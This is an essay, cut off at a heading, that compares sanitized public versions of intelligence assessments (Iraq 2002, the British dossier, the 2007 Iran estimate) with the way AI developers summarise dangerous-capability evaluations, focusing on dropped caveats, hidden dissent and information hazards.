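# Publishing AI capability findings without dangerous detail: lessons from declassified threat assessments

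## What is a sanitized public version?

A sanitized version is a version of a restricted document with the sensitive content cut, blurred or rewritten so that more people may read it. Governments have long issued such versions when they wanted to warn or persuade the public without giving away a secret. Companies that test AI models for dangerous abilities now face much the same task.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons, and the CIA published an unclassified paper on the same subject. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* compares a sentence from each. The secret version began "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin" and also named cyclosarin and VX. The public version began "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents" and put "probably including" before the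 same four names. The editors removed no spy's name or satellite from the sentence, only "We assess that", which told readers that analysts had drawn a conclusion and might be wrong. The public version therefore states the main claim as fact, although "probably" makes its list of agents less certain than the secret one.

### Classification in the United States

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most US government secrets. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold: the official has the authority to do so; the government owns, produced or controls the information; the information falls into one of eight categories; and the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. The categories include intelligence sources, weaknesses in infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.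 The level depends on the expected damage: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage, and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and information must stay unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether to classify it at all.

The President, the Vice President, agency heads and the officials to whom they delegate the power in writing can classify information for the first time, which is called an original decision. Far more people make derivative decisions, in which they copy an existing marking into a new document that repeats the secret. The last government-wide count, for 2017, found 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification.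 Here's Where to Start*.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency that writes a public version is usually describing its own work, so it has these motives. Outsiders can rarely tell whether officials obey. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New executive order gives DOGE more control of agency records* puts the share of classification that is needless at 75 to 90 percent. But the government stopped publishing its counts after 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor, so any such percentage is a rough guess.

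The 2009 order is apparently still in force. In March 2025 President Trump told agencies to check whether their policies led them to classify too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) submitted its review that June, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation thought the reviews might lead to a new classification order. None had appeared by the end of November 2026. The Public Interest Declassification Board advises the President on releasing records, and its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) covers a year of work on structural reform but mentions no successor to the order. The main exception to the order is nuclear weapons information, because a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs it.

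According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025), written for members of Congress, the agency that classified the information, the Director of National Intelligence and the President can declassify it. The Senate and House intelligence committees can also vote to disclose it. The President then has five days to object, and an objection can send the question to the full chamber. Any citizen or permanent resident may ask an agency to review a particular document, and may appeal a refusal to a panel drawn from several agencies. These procedures rely on somebody weighing the public interest against the danger to sources. How much they bind a president is doubtful. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reported that Trump had given one of his officials that freedom, and quoted a former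 official who feared for cyber exploits, foreign relationships and lives.

### Estimates, probability and confidence

The secret Iraq assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US intelligence agencies' joint formal assessment of a question. Kerr (2004) wrote in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* that an NIE is, or at least should be, the agencies' most authoritative assessment of its subject. It opens with the key judgments, a summary of the main conclusions. A hurried reader may read nothing else, so a change of wording there affects readers more than the same change on page 60.

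Judgments of this kind carry two different sorts of uncertainty. Probability is how likely an event is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, gives each probability term a fixed range in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015):

| Term | Equivalent term | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
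| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level, usually low, moderate or high, is a grade for the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. Someone who has examined a fair coin gives heads an even chance with high confidence, while a forecaster with no polls may give a candidate an even chance with low confidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

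Analysts also confuse likelihood with confidence. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains intelligence officers, illustrated the difference with two invented countries. An analyst may sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to write with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. The researchers found that most agencies had agreed on three confidence levels but not on the criteria for each, and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most products. ODNI's 2007 standards had required analysts to state a confidence level but did not define the term.

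Confidence in an assessment rests mainly on the quality of its sources, which are the first thing an editor cuts from a public version. The public may read "high confidence" and have no way to tell whether the judgment is based on a dozen independent reports or a single defector.

### Four ways to make a public version

The simplest kind is redaction, which removes specific passages and usually leaves a visible mark in their place. The paper with Sylvania and Freedonia is an example. ODNI released it in 2024 with names and contact details blanked out and short codes in the margin giving the legal ground for each cut. One sentence now refers to "Multiple blogs" with a gap where the platform's name was. Every remaining word is the original author's, and readers can see roughly how much is missing. The drawback is that an adversary can use the gaps to try to work out what was removed.

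A summary is a new, shorter text whose author chooses what to leave out and how to phrase the rest. The danger is that readers cannot see where material was left out. A summary is also not safe to publish just because it is short. The 9/11 Commission's staff condensed three years of presidential intelligence briefings into 7,000 words, and more than two decades later the Public Interest Declassification Board was still asking for the summary's release.

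US intelligence agencies have a formal way of rewriting reports at a lower level of detail, called the tearline. The name comes from a line on the report below which a reader could tear off the part fit for wider circulation. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* defines a tearline as a portion that gives the substance of a more restricted report without identifying its sources, methods or operations. Writers may leave out, among other things, covert action and information that a foreign government shared on conditions, but the facts and judgments they include must stay consistent with the original. For some unevaluated threats inside the United States, they must also label the source's credibility, even if only as "undetermined". An agency that refuses a request for a tearline has to give a reason, and the requester can appeal.

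The CIA's sentence about "renewed production" would be hard to reconcile with the consistency rule, but the directive was issued ten years later. Even now, the duty to attach tearlines, the only requirement written for this problem, does not cover NIEs, the documents that most influence public argument.

The fourth way is to substitute a harmless example, as the university's researchers did with their two imaginary countries. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Carter Musheno recounts a more serious example from biology. Researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses. Whatever their reasons for choosing phages, the experiment shows that AI can design a working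 viral genome, and the published result concerns a virus that infects only bacteria. Readers have to trust that the harmless example resembles the dangerous one, which is a lot to assume here because a virus that infects people may be far harder to design.

### Hiding how one knows, and hiding how to do it

Intelligence agencies mostly hide how they know something, such as who told them, which cable they tapped or what a satellite can resolve. Officials call these "sources and methods", where a "method" is a way of collecting information. Biosecurity bodies and AI testers use "method" to mean a procedure, such as the steps for making a pathogen or breaking into a network, and such procedures are mostly what they hide. A single clause of Executive Order 13526 covers both kinds of secret, exempting human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction from the normal time limits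 on secrecy. All other classified information should receive a date or event for its release, normally within 10 years and at most 25.

AI testers deal with the second sort of secret when they run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. They usually want to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model or a publication compared with what was already available. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who owns the textbook. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet.

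Odds ratios are easy to misread. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 34 percent in the AI group; if 50 percent had, it would mean about 82 percent. Readers would learn very little from a public version that gave the ratio without the base rate. The second study that CSIS cites tested whether people could carry out a task, rather than write a plan for one. In that laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage task. A public version that left this out would also mislead readers.

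Testers who withhold a biological recipe can often still publish the sample size, comparison group, scoring rule and result, none of which would help anyone grow a virus. An intelligence agency that hides a source also hides the evidence for its claim. Secrecy is therefore a weaker excuse for leaving out evidence in a biological study than in an intelligence estimate. It is a stronger excuse in computer security, where the best proof that a model can break a program is a working exploit.

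The two kinds of secret also age differently. Nobody can work out an informant's name by reasoning alone, and the name may endanger no one after the informant dies. Other people can rediscover a technique even if the first person to find it never publishes, so withholding it only gives defenders time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fix, but a way of making a pathogen more dangerous doesn't become obsolete like this.

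The law also differs. The executive order covers only information that the US government owns, produced or controls, so its rule against hiding error does not bind a company that cuts an embarrassing result from its model report, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Nobody can demand a mandatory review of the cut, either. Developers' motives are also more mixed. CSIS advises them to disclose enough for auditing while withholding instructions for misuse and details that would help someone steal their intellectual property. The second kind of cut protects the company rather than the public, but outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

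Some lessons apply fully to AI reports. The phrase "we assess" reveals neither an informant's identity nor dangerous instructions, so an AI developer has no better excuse for dropping it than the CIA had. The order also lets officials classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Similarly, a tester who clears each paragraph of a report separately can miss what the paragraphs reveal together.

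"Information hazard" is the general term for what testers fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2011 as a risk of harm that arises from the spread of true information. Bostrom separated hazards in detailed data, such as a pathogen's genome, from hazards in an idea, and added that merely drawing attention to something already public can be dangerous. Redaction and rewriting deal with data but do much less about the idea, because the purpose of the public version is usually to report that a model can now do something.

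### How a release fails, and how anyone finds out

A public version can fail by giving an attacker usable detail, or by misleading the public and leaving them unable to check its claims. Cutting detail to prevent the first failure makes the second more likely. One document can still fail in both ways, for example if its summary is overconfident and its technical appendix carelessly includes usable detail.

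The most obvious evidence people later use to judge a public version is what turned out to be true. After the 2003 invasion, for example, searchers looked for the weapons of mass destruction Iraq was believed to have and did not find them. But such evidence tests whether the secret assessment was right, not whether the public version was faithful to it. A public version can faithfully summarize a mistaken estimate, or exaggerate an estimate and turn out to be true by luck. To judge faithfulness, somebody has to compare the two texts.

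Inquiries can compare a public version with the classified original because their staff may read both. The Senate Intelligence Committee published more than 500 pages on the Iraq intelligence estimate in July 2004. Everyone else can make the comparison when more of the original is declassified. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that requests and publishes government records, counted three releases of the estimate: the unclassified paper of October 2002, published a week before Congress voted on the war; the key findings and some further paragraphs in July 2003; and a CIA response to the group's own request in June 2004, which kept almost the whole document secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) had already used the parts released in 2003 to check the public paper against the original, and found "striking differences".

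The last kind of evidence is use by adversaries, which is by far the hardest to collect. An attacker who learns something from a public report has no reason to acknowledge it, and one who already knew it leaves the same traces. Years without an attack may mean that the editors removed the right details, or that nobody dangerous read the report. Historians can show that a report misled the public far more easily than they can show that it helped an attacker.

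## What went wrong with the public paper on Iraq's weapons?

The National Intelligence Council, a small group of senior analysts that writes estimates for all the US intelligence agencies, wrote the secret assessment of October 2002, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). The agencies' chiefs approved it on October 1. On October 4 the government published the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), an official white paper for the public. Both documents open with key judgments, and many of the sentences match almost word for word. After the White House released the secret key judgments in July 2003, an Australian parliamentary committee reprinted them in *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* and underlined whatever the public version had lacked.

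| Program | Classified estimate | White paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 metric tons | "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" | Drops the admission of thin evidence |
| Biological program | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active | Drops "we judge" |
| Biological agents | "We judge Iraq has some", deliverable by missiles, sprayers and other means | "Iraq has some", with the same means, "including potentially against the US Homeland" | Drops "we judge"; adds a threat |
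| Nuclear program | "in the view of most agencies", Iraq is rebuilding it; State Department disagrees | "most analysts assess" that Iraq is rebuilding it | Drops State's dissent |
| Aluminum tubes | Most agencies see "compelling evidence" of uranium enrichment; Energy and State Departments disagree | Most specialists think so, "but some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons | Drops the dissenters' names and State's reasons |
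| Drones | "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent"; Air Force disagrees | "most analysts believe" the same | Drops the Air Force's dissent |

The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counted five key findings that lost "we judge" or "we assess" in the public white paper. One of them also changed its subject. On weapons of mass destruction (WMD), the analysts had written in the secret version, "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts". In the white paper, this became "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts", which turned a remark about how little the analysts could see into an accusation against Iraq. Soon after that finding in the secret version, the analysts added that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs. A form of this admission appears several pages into the white paper rather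 than at the front, and there the drafters blame the gap on Iraqi concealment.

### What "most" and "some" concealed

High-strength aluminum tubes, which Iraq had tried to buy in large numbers, were the main physical evidence for a nuclear program. They could have been rotors for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb, or bodies for artillery rockets. "Most agencies" thought they were for centrifuges. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), that majority was four agencies, and two of them, one that intercepts communications and one that takes satellite pictures, do not weigh evidence from all sources. The four agencies that do were split evenly. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Energy Department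 and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not.

The Energy Department employed the government's nuclear experts. State's analysts accepted their view that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and also cited the very large quantities, the way Iraq had tested the tubes and how little it had done to hide the purchases. None of this reached the public. A reader told that most specialists think one thing and some think another will probably imagine a lopsided vote among equals, when the sides were tied and the centrifuge experts were among the "some".

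The same agencies split three to one on the wider question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, with only State in doubt. The white paper said instead that "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons", a sentence with no counterpart in the secret key judgments. That claim is just about defensible, because State's analysts did believe that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep up related capabilities. But they found no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive program, and they refused to guess when it might have a bomb.

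The white paper left out the Air Force's dissent about Iraq's drones, hinting at the dispute only with the phrase "most analysts believe". The Air Force had primary responsibility for technical analysis of drones. Its intelligence chief had written that the small size of Iraq's new drone strongly suggested it was for reconnaissance, although it could in principle carry a chemical or biological agent. The Los Angeles Times noted that President Bush then cited the drones as a danger to the United States in a televised speech that month.

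The added words about the "US Homeland" are harder to explain than any of the cuts. In the secret estimate, analysts thought Iraq was for now stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. They expected it to attempt one if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge, but had low confidence even in that. The white paper included the threat but left out the conditions. Priest (2004), in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data*, set the added words beside Bush's claim, three days after publication, that Iraq could decide "on any given day" to give such a weapon to a terrorist. Senate staff asked the CIA's then director, George Tenet, and the official who had overseen the estimate, Stuart Cohen, who added the words. A committee aide told the Los Angeles Times that neither man knew.

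Nearly all the changes made Iraq look more dangerous. Senator John D. Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said they all did, but the Carnegie Endowment also found cuts that made the public version less frightening, such as the removal of a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The white paper's key judgments also omit the even chance that Iraq's biological program included smallpox, and an attempt to buy route-planning software and map data that could have helped drones find targets in the United States. A drafter who cared only about alarming people would have kept these details, so some of the cuts must have had another purpose.

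### A public version older than its original

The white paper began as a separate project from the estimate. On May 8, 2002, after a White House meeting, an assistant to the CIA's deputy director asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence heard testimony that the request came from the deputies' committee of the National Security Council, a group of officials just below cabinet rank. A CIA analyst had an early draft by May 22, but work continued only intermittently through the summer because nobody had set a deadline.

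The historian John Prados later obtained a July draft and showed, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (2008), that it already had the illustrations and much of the argument of the final paper. The draft's summary, in the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), states flatly that "Iraq has stockpiles of CW and BW agents and munitions", where CW and BW mean chemical and biological weapons. So the confident tone was there two months before anyone in Congress asked for an estimate. In August the CIA sent a paper with the same title, perhaps a later draft, to the cabinet-level committee on national security. In a covering note in *Iraq Papers for the Principals Committee* (2002), the CIA recommended the set of papers as a common basis for "developing testimony and public statements".

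Senators began asking for an estimate on September 9, and Senator Richard Durbin asked for an unclassified summary too. By then the officer in charge of the white paper had decided that its summary was weak. The council's staff therefore took the key judgments from the new estimate, removed what they thought they had to, and put the result at the front of the existing white paper.

A patient reader in October 2002 could have noticed that the paper's chapters did not quite support its key judgments. According to the key judgments, Baghdad "has begun renewed production" of chemical agents, but the chapter on chemical weapons describes plants that Iraq could quickly divert to such production. The key judgments also describe every key part of the biological program as active, while the chapter on biological weapons begins by explaining that Iraq could convert vaccine and pesticide plants and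 "already may have done so". The chemical chapter also gives readers reasoning they can dispute, since it bases the belief in a stockpile on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on its present capacity.

Prados goes further and argues that the drafters rewrote the paper to please the administration, since its changes after July resemble comments from a Pentagon policy office. The resemblance suggests that the drafters were following the comments but doesn't prove it. The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure caused the agencies' exaggerations. But in a statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004), Rockefeller said the committee's members still disagreed about pressure and had put off the question of how officials used the intelligence. The dates alone show only that officials wanted a public case before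 they had a current joint assessment to base it on.

### Two different errors

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence criticized the estimate at least as severely as the white paper. For the weapons part of its inquiry, its staff reviewed more than 20,000 pages of documents and interviewed over 160 people. The committee concluded that most of the major key judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". Only the judgments on ballistic missiles were well supported. Most of what analysts knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. Lacking much newer information, they assumed that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons.

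Analysts saw a particular type of tanker truck and took it as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. From that they inferred that Iraq had renewed production and had stocked up to 500 tons of agent, much of it within the past year. Each step may have been reasonable as a guess. But in what the committee called "layering", the last step left out the uncertainty of the earlier ones, so a reader of the estimate could not have known how much depended on the truck.

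The key judgments of the secret estimate had already dropped caveats from its long chapters before the white paper's editors cut more. The key judgments include the sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" without a "we judge". A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee's staff that this sentence should have had one of the caveats in the body of the estimate. A State Department analyst said that, with more time, the key judgments could have better reflected "what was in the back of the book".

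The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report left open whether the judgments were true, because the search for weapons in Iraq was still going on. But the committee's chairman, Senator Pat Roberts, said on the day the report was released that the judgments were wrong. The committee returned to the question in *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006).

The white paper also misreported the estimate. The committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public", that leaving out the dissenters' names gave an incomplete picture of the debate, and that the homeland phrase conveyed a threat inconsistent with the classified text. The committee's report came out with most of its reasoning on these points blacked out. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004),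 the CIA was still reviewing those pages at the time.

A more faithful white paper would hardly have helped on the central claim, because the sentence that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons is the same in both the white paper and the estimate. The white paper left out the estimate's list of confidence levels, which rated Iraq's possession of these weapons as high confidence. Publishing that list would have made Americans more certain of something false. But they would also have learned that the agencies had low confidence about when Saddam would use such weapons and whether he would ever share them with al-Qaeda, which was worth knowing for a public deciding whether Iraq was an urgent danger.

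The dissents on the tubes and the drones would have helped more, because they were the parts of the estimate on those subjects that held up best, but the editors had cut or blurred them. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency returned to Iraq in late 2002, they found that everything there fitted Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets. The Senate committee thought the Air Force's footnote described the intelligence on the drones more accurately than the main text did.

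### Did the cuts protect anything?

People who worked on the two documents gave several reasons for how they turned out, and the reasons are not equally good.

Haste is a fair excuse for parts of the estimate. Estimates usually take three to six months, and this one took about three weeks. The council skipped its usual panel of outside experts, which its vice chairman thought would only have been "an amen chorus". One State Department analyst disagreed with the judgment on drones but never joined the Air Force's footnote, which he or she blamed on "the speed of the process", so the recorded dissents understate the disagreement. Still, the committee did not believe that more time would have fixed the basic flaws. Haste explains even less about the white paper, which had been in progress since May, and deleting "we judge" from finished sentences took extra time.

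Paul Pillar, the officer in charge of the white paper, said that he dropped "we" for reasons of style. In May he did not yet know whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name or the government's, and if it was the government's, readers could not have told who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below was a judgment. Pillar did not champion the war, and Frontline's *Paul Pillar* describes him as a later critic of the way politics had shaped the intelligence. But he could have dropped "we" and kept the caveats. The committee pointed to a 1998 white paper that used "we" only once and relied on phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

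The 2002 paper itself contains better evidence against the excuse. "We assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons" became "Saddam probably does not yet have nuclear weapons". On chemical fillings for missile warheads, "We assess that they possess" became "probably possess". The drafters kept the doubt in both sentences by replacing "we assess" with "probably". They could have done the same in the sentences on biological weapons but didn't. In the nuclear sentence, keeping the doubt also made Iraq sound more dangerous, because it left open the possibility that Saddam already had a bomb.

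The White House had asked what weapons Iraq possessed, while a senator had asked for the estimate to address how Iraq might use them. The officer said he had left out the section on use for that reason. This would be a reasonable editorial decision if the drafters had kept to it, but the public paper mentioned a possible attack on the US homeland, which is a use.

Some of the changes do seem to protect secrets. The estimate attributed one finding to "clandestine reporting" and the story about the mapping software to "special intelligence", a term that usually means intercepted communications. The public key judgments omit both references. The editors also made some figures less precise without changing their meaning much. About 25,000 centrifuges became "a few tens of thousands", and a first bomb in 2007 to 2009 became one in "the last half of the decade". An adversary would learn less about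 the agencies' calculations, but the public would still know roughly what the agencies had concluded.

Admissions of ignorance are harder to handle. Tenet wrote in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* that the agencies did not want to hand Saddam "a blueprint of our intelligence capabilities and shortcomings". This is a serious argument, because if Saddam had learned that the CIA had little specific information on his chemical stockpile, he would have known that the CIA had no good source close to the stockpile. But the need to keep a gap secret does not justify a firmer claim. The drafters could have left out the reason for their doubt and still expressed the doubt, for instance by writing that Iraq "may" have a stockpile.

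Tenet's letter also weakens the case for some of the secrecy. He sent it after Senator Bob Graham, who had read the classified estimate, protested about the white paper. Within days of the white paper's publication, Tenet had declassified the judgment that Iraq was unlikely to attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons unless provoked. Nothing about the sources had changed in that time. As Priest observed, Tenet had resisted producing an estimate for Congress at all, and without one the distortions would have been much harder to detect.

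The council had another reason for not naming the agencies that doubted that the tubes were for a nuclear program. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that explanation as a cover story. But the white paper already disclosed that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so Iraq could have used the cover story anyway. Naming the agencies would have given Iraq very little more information, while showing Americans that the doubters were the nuclear experts.

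### The British dossier and the trailers

Britain made a similar mistake at almost the same time. The UK government was circulating papers on a public account of weapons programs by March 2002, and published its dossier on Iraq on September 24 of that year. It told readers in the executive summary that the dossier's judgments reflected the views of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces Britain's most authoritative assessments. The dossier became notorious for the claim that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

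An official review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004 that it had found no deliberate distortion in the British dossier. The dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, but not beyond them. However, the review considered it a serious weakness that the dossier did not make clear the secret assessments' warnings about how thin the evidence was. It also criticized the dossier for including the 45-minute claim without explaining what kind of weapon it was thought to concern. Intelligence officers had assumed it meant short-range battlefield munitions, while newspapers wrote about missiles that could reach Cyprus. The review also found that publishing the dossier under the Joint Intelligence Committee's name had led people to put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear.

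The other case came after the invasion, on May 28, 2003, when the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published a paper on two trailers found in northern Iraq. They called the trailers the strongest evidence yet that Iraq had been hiding a biological weapons program. They considered the Iraqi explanation, that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, and dismissed it as a cover story. The trailers seemed to confirm what the agencies had long believed about mobile laboratories. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that most of that belief came from one human source, a defector code-named Curveball, whom US intelligence had never been able to question directly. Prados describes Curveball's allegations as false.

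In 2006 Joby Warrick of the Washington Post reported that a team of American and British technical experts, sent by the Pentagon to examine the trailers, had unanimously rejected the biological explanation. The team had sent its findings to Washington on May 27, the day before the paper appeared. Officials replied that the report was preliminary and that other specialists had disagreed, which was true, but the public heard nothing of the dispute. The US-led survey group that searched Iraq concluded in 2004 that the trailers were almost certainly for hydrogen. The agencies had published a firm conclusion while experts who had examined the trailers were telling them the opposite, and had kept the experts' report secret, which is a different failure from removing caveats from a finished estimate.

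### Reducing an AI evaluation to a headline

A dangerous-capability evaluation can lose its caveats much as the Iraq estimate did. Testers keep detailed records, someone turns them into a chapter, and other people write the summary and the headline. Suppose the testers write: "We judge that the model gave novices useful help with one stage of making a pathogen, but only twelve people took part." A headline writer may have to leave out which stage it was for safety, but leaving out "we judge", "one stage" and the number of people doesn't make anyone safer.

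The error can also make a model seem safer than the evidence shows, and a company that wants to sell the model has a reason to prefer that. "The model did not complete the attack in the ten hours we gave it" easily becomes "the model cannot carry out the attack", which drops the qualification, as the white paper did with its own findings.

Disagreement among graders needs similar care. If four out of six graders think that a model's laboratory plan would work, but the two who disagree are the only virologists, then "most experts" is accurate but badly misleading. A developer could report the dissenters' specialty without revealing any of the plan. Layers of inference can mislead readers too. A high score on a multiple-choice test may support a guess that the model can solve problems in a laboratory, and that guess may support a claim about uplift. Readers who see the claim in a headline should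 be able to find out that it rests on a multiple-choice test.

Sometimes a caveat will be dangerous to publish. An AI developer might not want to announce, for example, that its monitoring misses a certain kind of attack. It then has the same choice that Tenet's drafters had, and the honest course is to withhold the detail and weaken its public safety claim to match.

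## How were later public intelligence summaries judged?

After Iraq, US intelligence agencies changed how they write and explain their judgments. In 2004 Congress made ODNI responsible for the quality of analysis, and in June 2007 ODNI issued common standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203. It revised them in January 2015 and June 2023, according to the agencies' web page *IC Analytic Standards*. ODNI tells analysts to be objective, timely and independent of politics, to draw on all available sources, and to follow nine rules of method. Several rules seem to respond to the Iraq estimate. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, weigh other explanations, acknowledge contrary evidence and explain any change from earlier judgments. They should also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. None of the nine rules covers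 turning a secret product into a public one.

By late 2007, estimates also carried a box that explained phrases such as "we judge" and "high confidence" and warned that even a high-confidence judgment can be wrong. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* objected that the agencies used the word "confidence" differently in the estimates themselves. The box implied that confidence goes with a stated likelihood, but in that year's estimate on Iran, analysts gave some confidence levels with no likelihood. They also wrote, with "low confidence", that Iran "probably" had imported some material usable in a bomb, a combination that ODNI later banned.

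### The 2007 estimate on Iran

On December 3, 2007, ODNI published the key judgments of a new NIE on Iran's nuclear program. They opened with the high-confidence judgment that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". The same sentence also said that Iran was at least keeping open the option of a bomb. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design work and secret uranium processing or enrichment, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared to inspectors.

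For most governments, the problem was Iran's declared enrichment. The UN Security Council had demanded in 2006 that Iran stop it, and then imposed sanctions. Designing a bomb is well-understood engineering, so how soon a country can get one depends mostly on how fast it can accumulate enriched uranium. The agencies' forecast of when Iran would have enough had hardly changed since 2005. They thought it might have enough by late 2009, though this was very unlikely, and would more probably have it between 2010 and 2015. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a case study the CIA published, criticized the key judgments for never explaining that the timing depended mostly on uranium.

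ODNI released the key judgments almost unchanged, with the box on vocabulary and a table comparing the new judgments with those of 2005. It also printed disagreements, noting for example that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire weapons program. The full document had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes. ODNI withheld the rest of it, including an annex on other ways to read the new intelligence. In *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2008) complained that the public had received a stunning reversal without the evidence behind it.

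The analysts had not expected the public to read any of the assessment. According to Treverton, a nearly finished draft in June 2007 largely repeated the 2005 view that Iran wanted nuclear weapons. New intelligence then came in, and analysts spent months checking it, partly in case Iran had planted it. The agency heads met on November 27 and began by deciding not to publish. They put the halt first because it was the biggest change, and Directive 203 required them to highlight changes. President Bush decided over the following weekend to release the key judgments because he expected a leak. The United States had also used its earlier assessment to persuade other countries, so it was arguably obliged to tell them the assessment had changed.

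Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, called the affair "a Greek tragedy" because the text "was not written to be public". He could not rewrite it for ordinary readers because Congress would have compared the two versions and accused the White House of manipulating intelligence again. After the Iraq white paper, officials were so wary of changing the analysts' wording that they published a text meant for specialists.

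This was more avoidable than Hadley's account suggests. The Carnegie Endowment noted that month that a defense law passed more than a year earlier had required both a classified estimate and an unclassified summary. The Federation of American Scientists made the same point after an official explained the release as a response to the changed assessment. Analysts could therefore have planned a public version from the start, written for people who did not know that enrichment was the main worry. But in October the Director of National Intelligence, Michael McConnell, had adopted a policy against declassifying key judgments.

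Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the release a "great victory", while Bush's opponents took it as proof that he had exaggerated another threat. Bush later wrote that support for new sanctions had faded and wondered whether analysts had overcorrected for Iraq. John Bolton, his former ambassador to the UN, asked why the summary opened with the halt if that was not the most important point. Treverton found Bolton's criticism "overheated but not wrong".

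The judgment itself held up much better. Senior intelligence officials repeated the estimate's main findings through early 2012. In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency also concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, although some activities continued afterwards. The public text was faithful to the secret one, and its main claim was roughly right, but many readers still misunderstood the danger.

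McConnell concluded that agencies should avoid publishing key judgments, but should write them with full context in case they had to publish them. Treverton advised assuming that key judgments will become public and opening with a warning about what the estimate does not cover.

### Russia and the 2016 election

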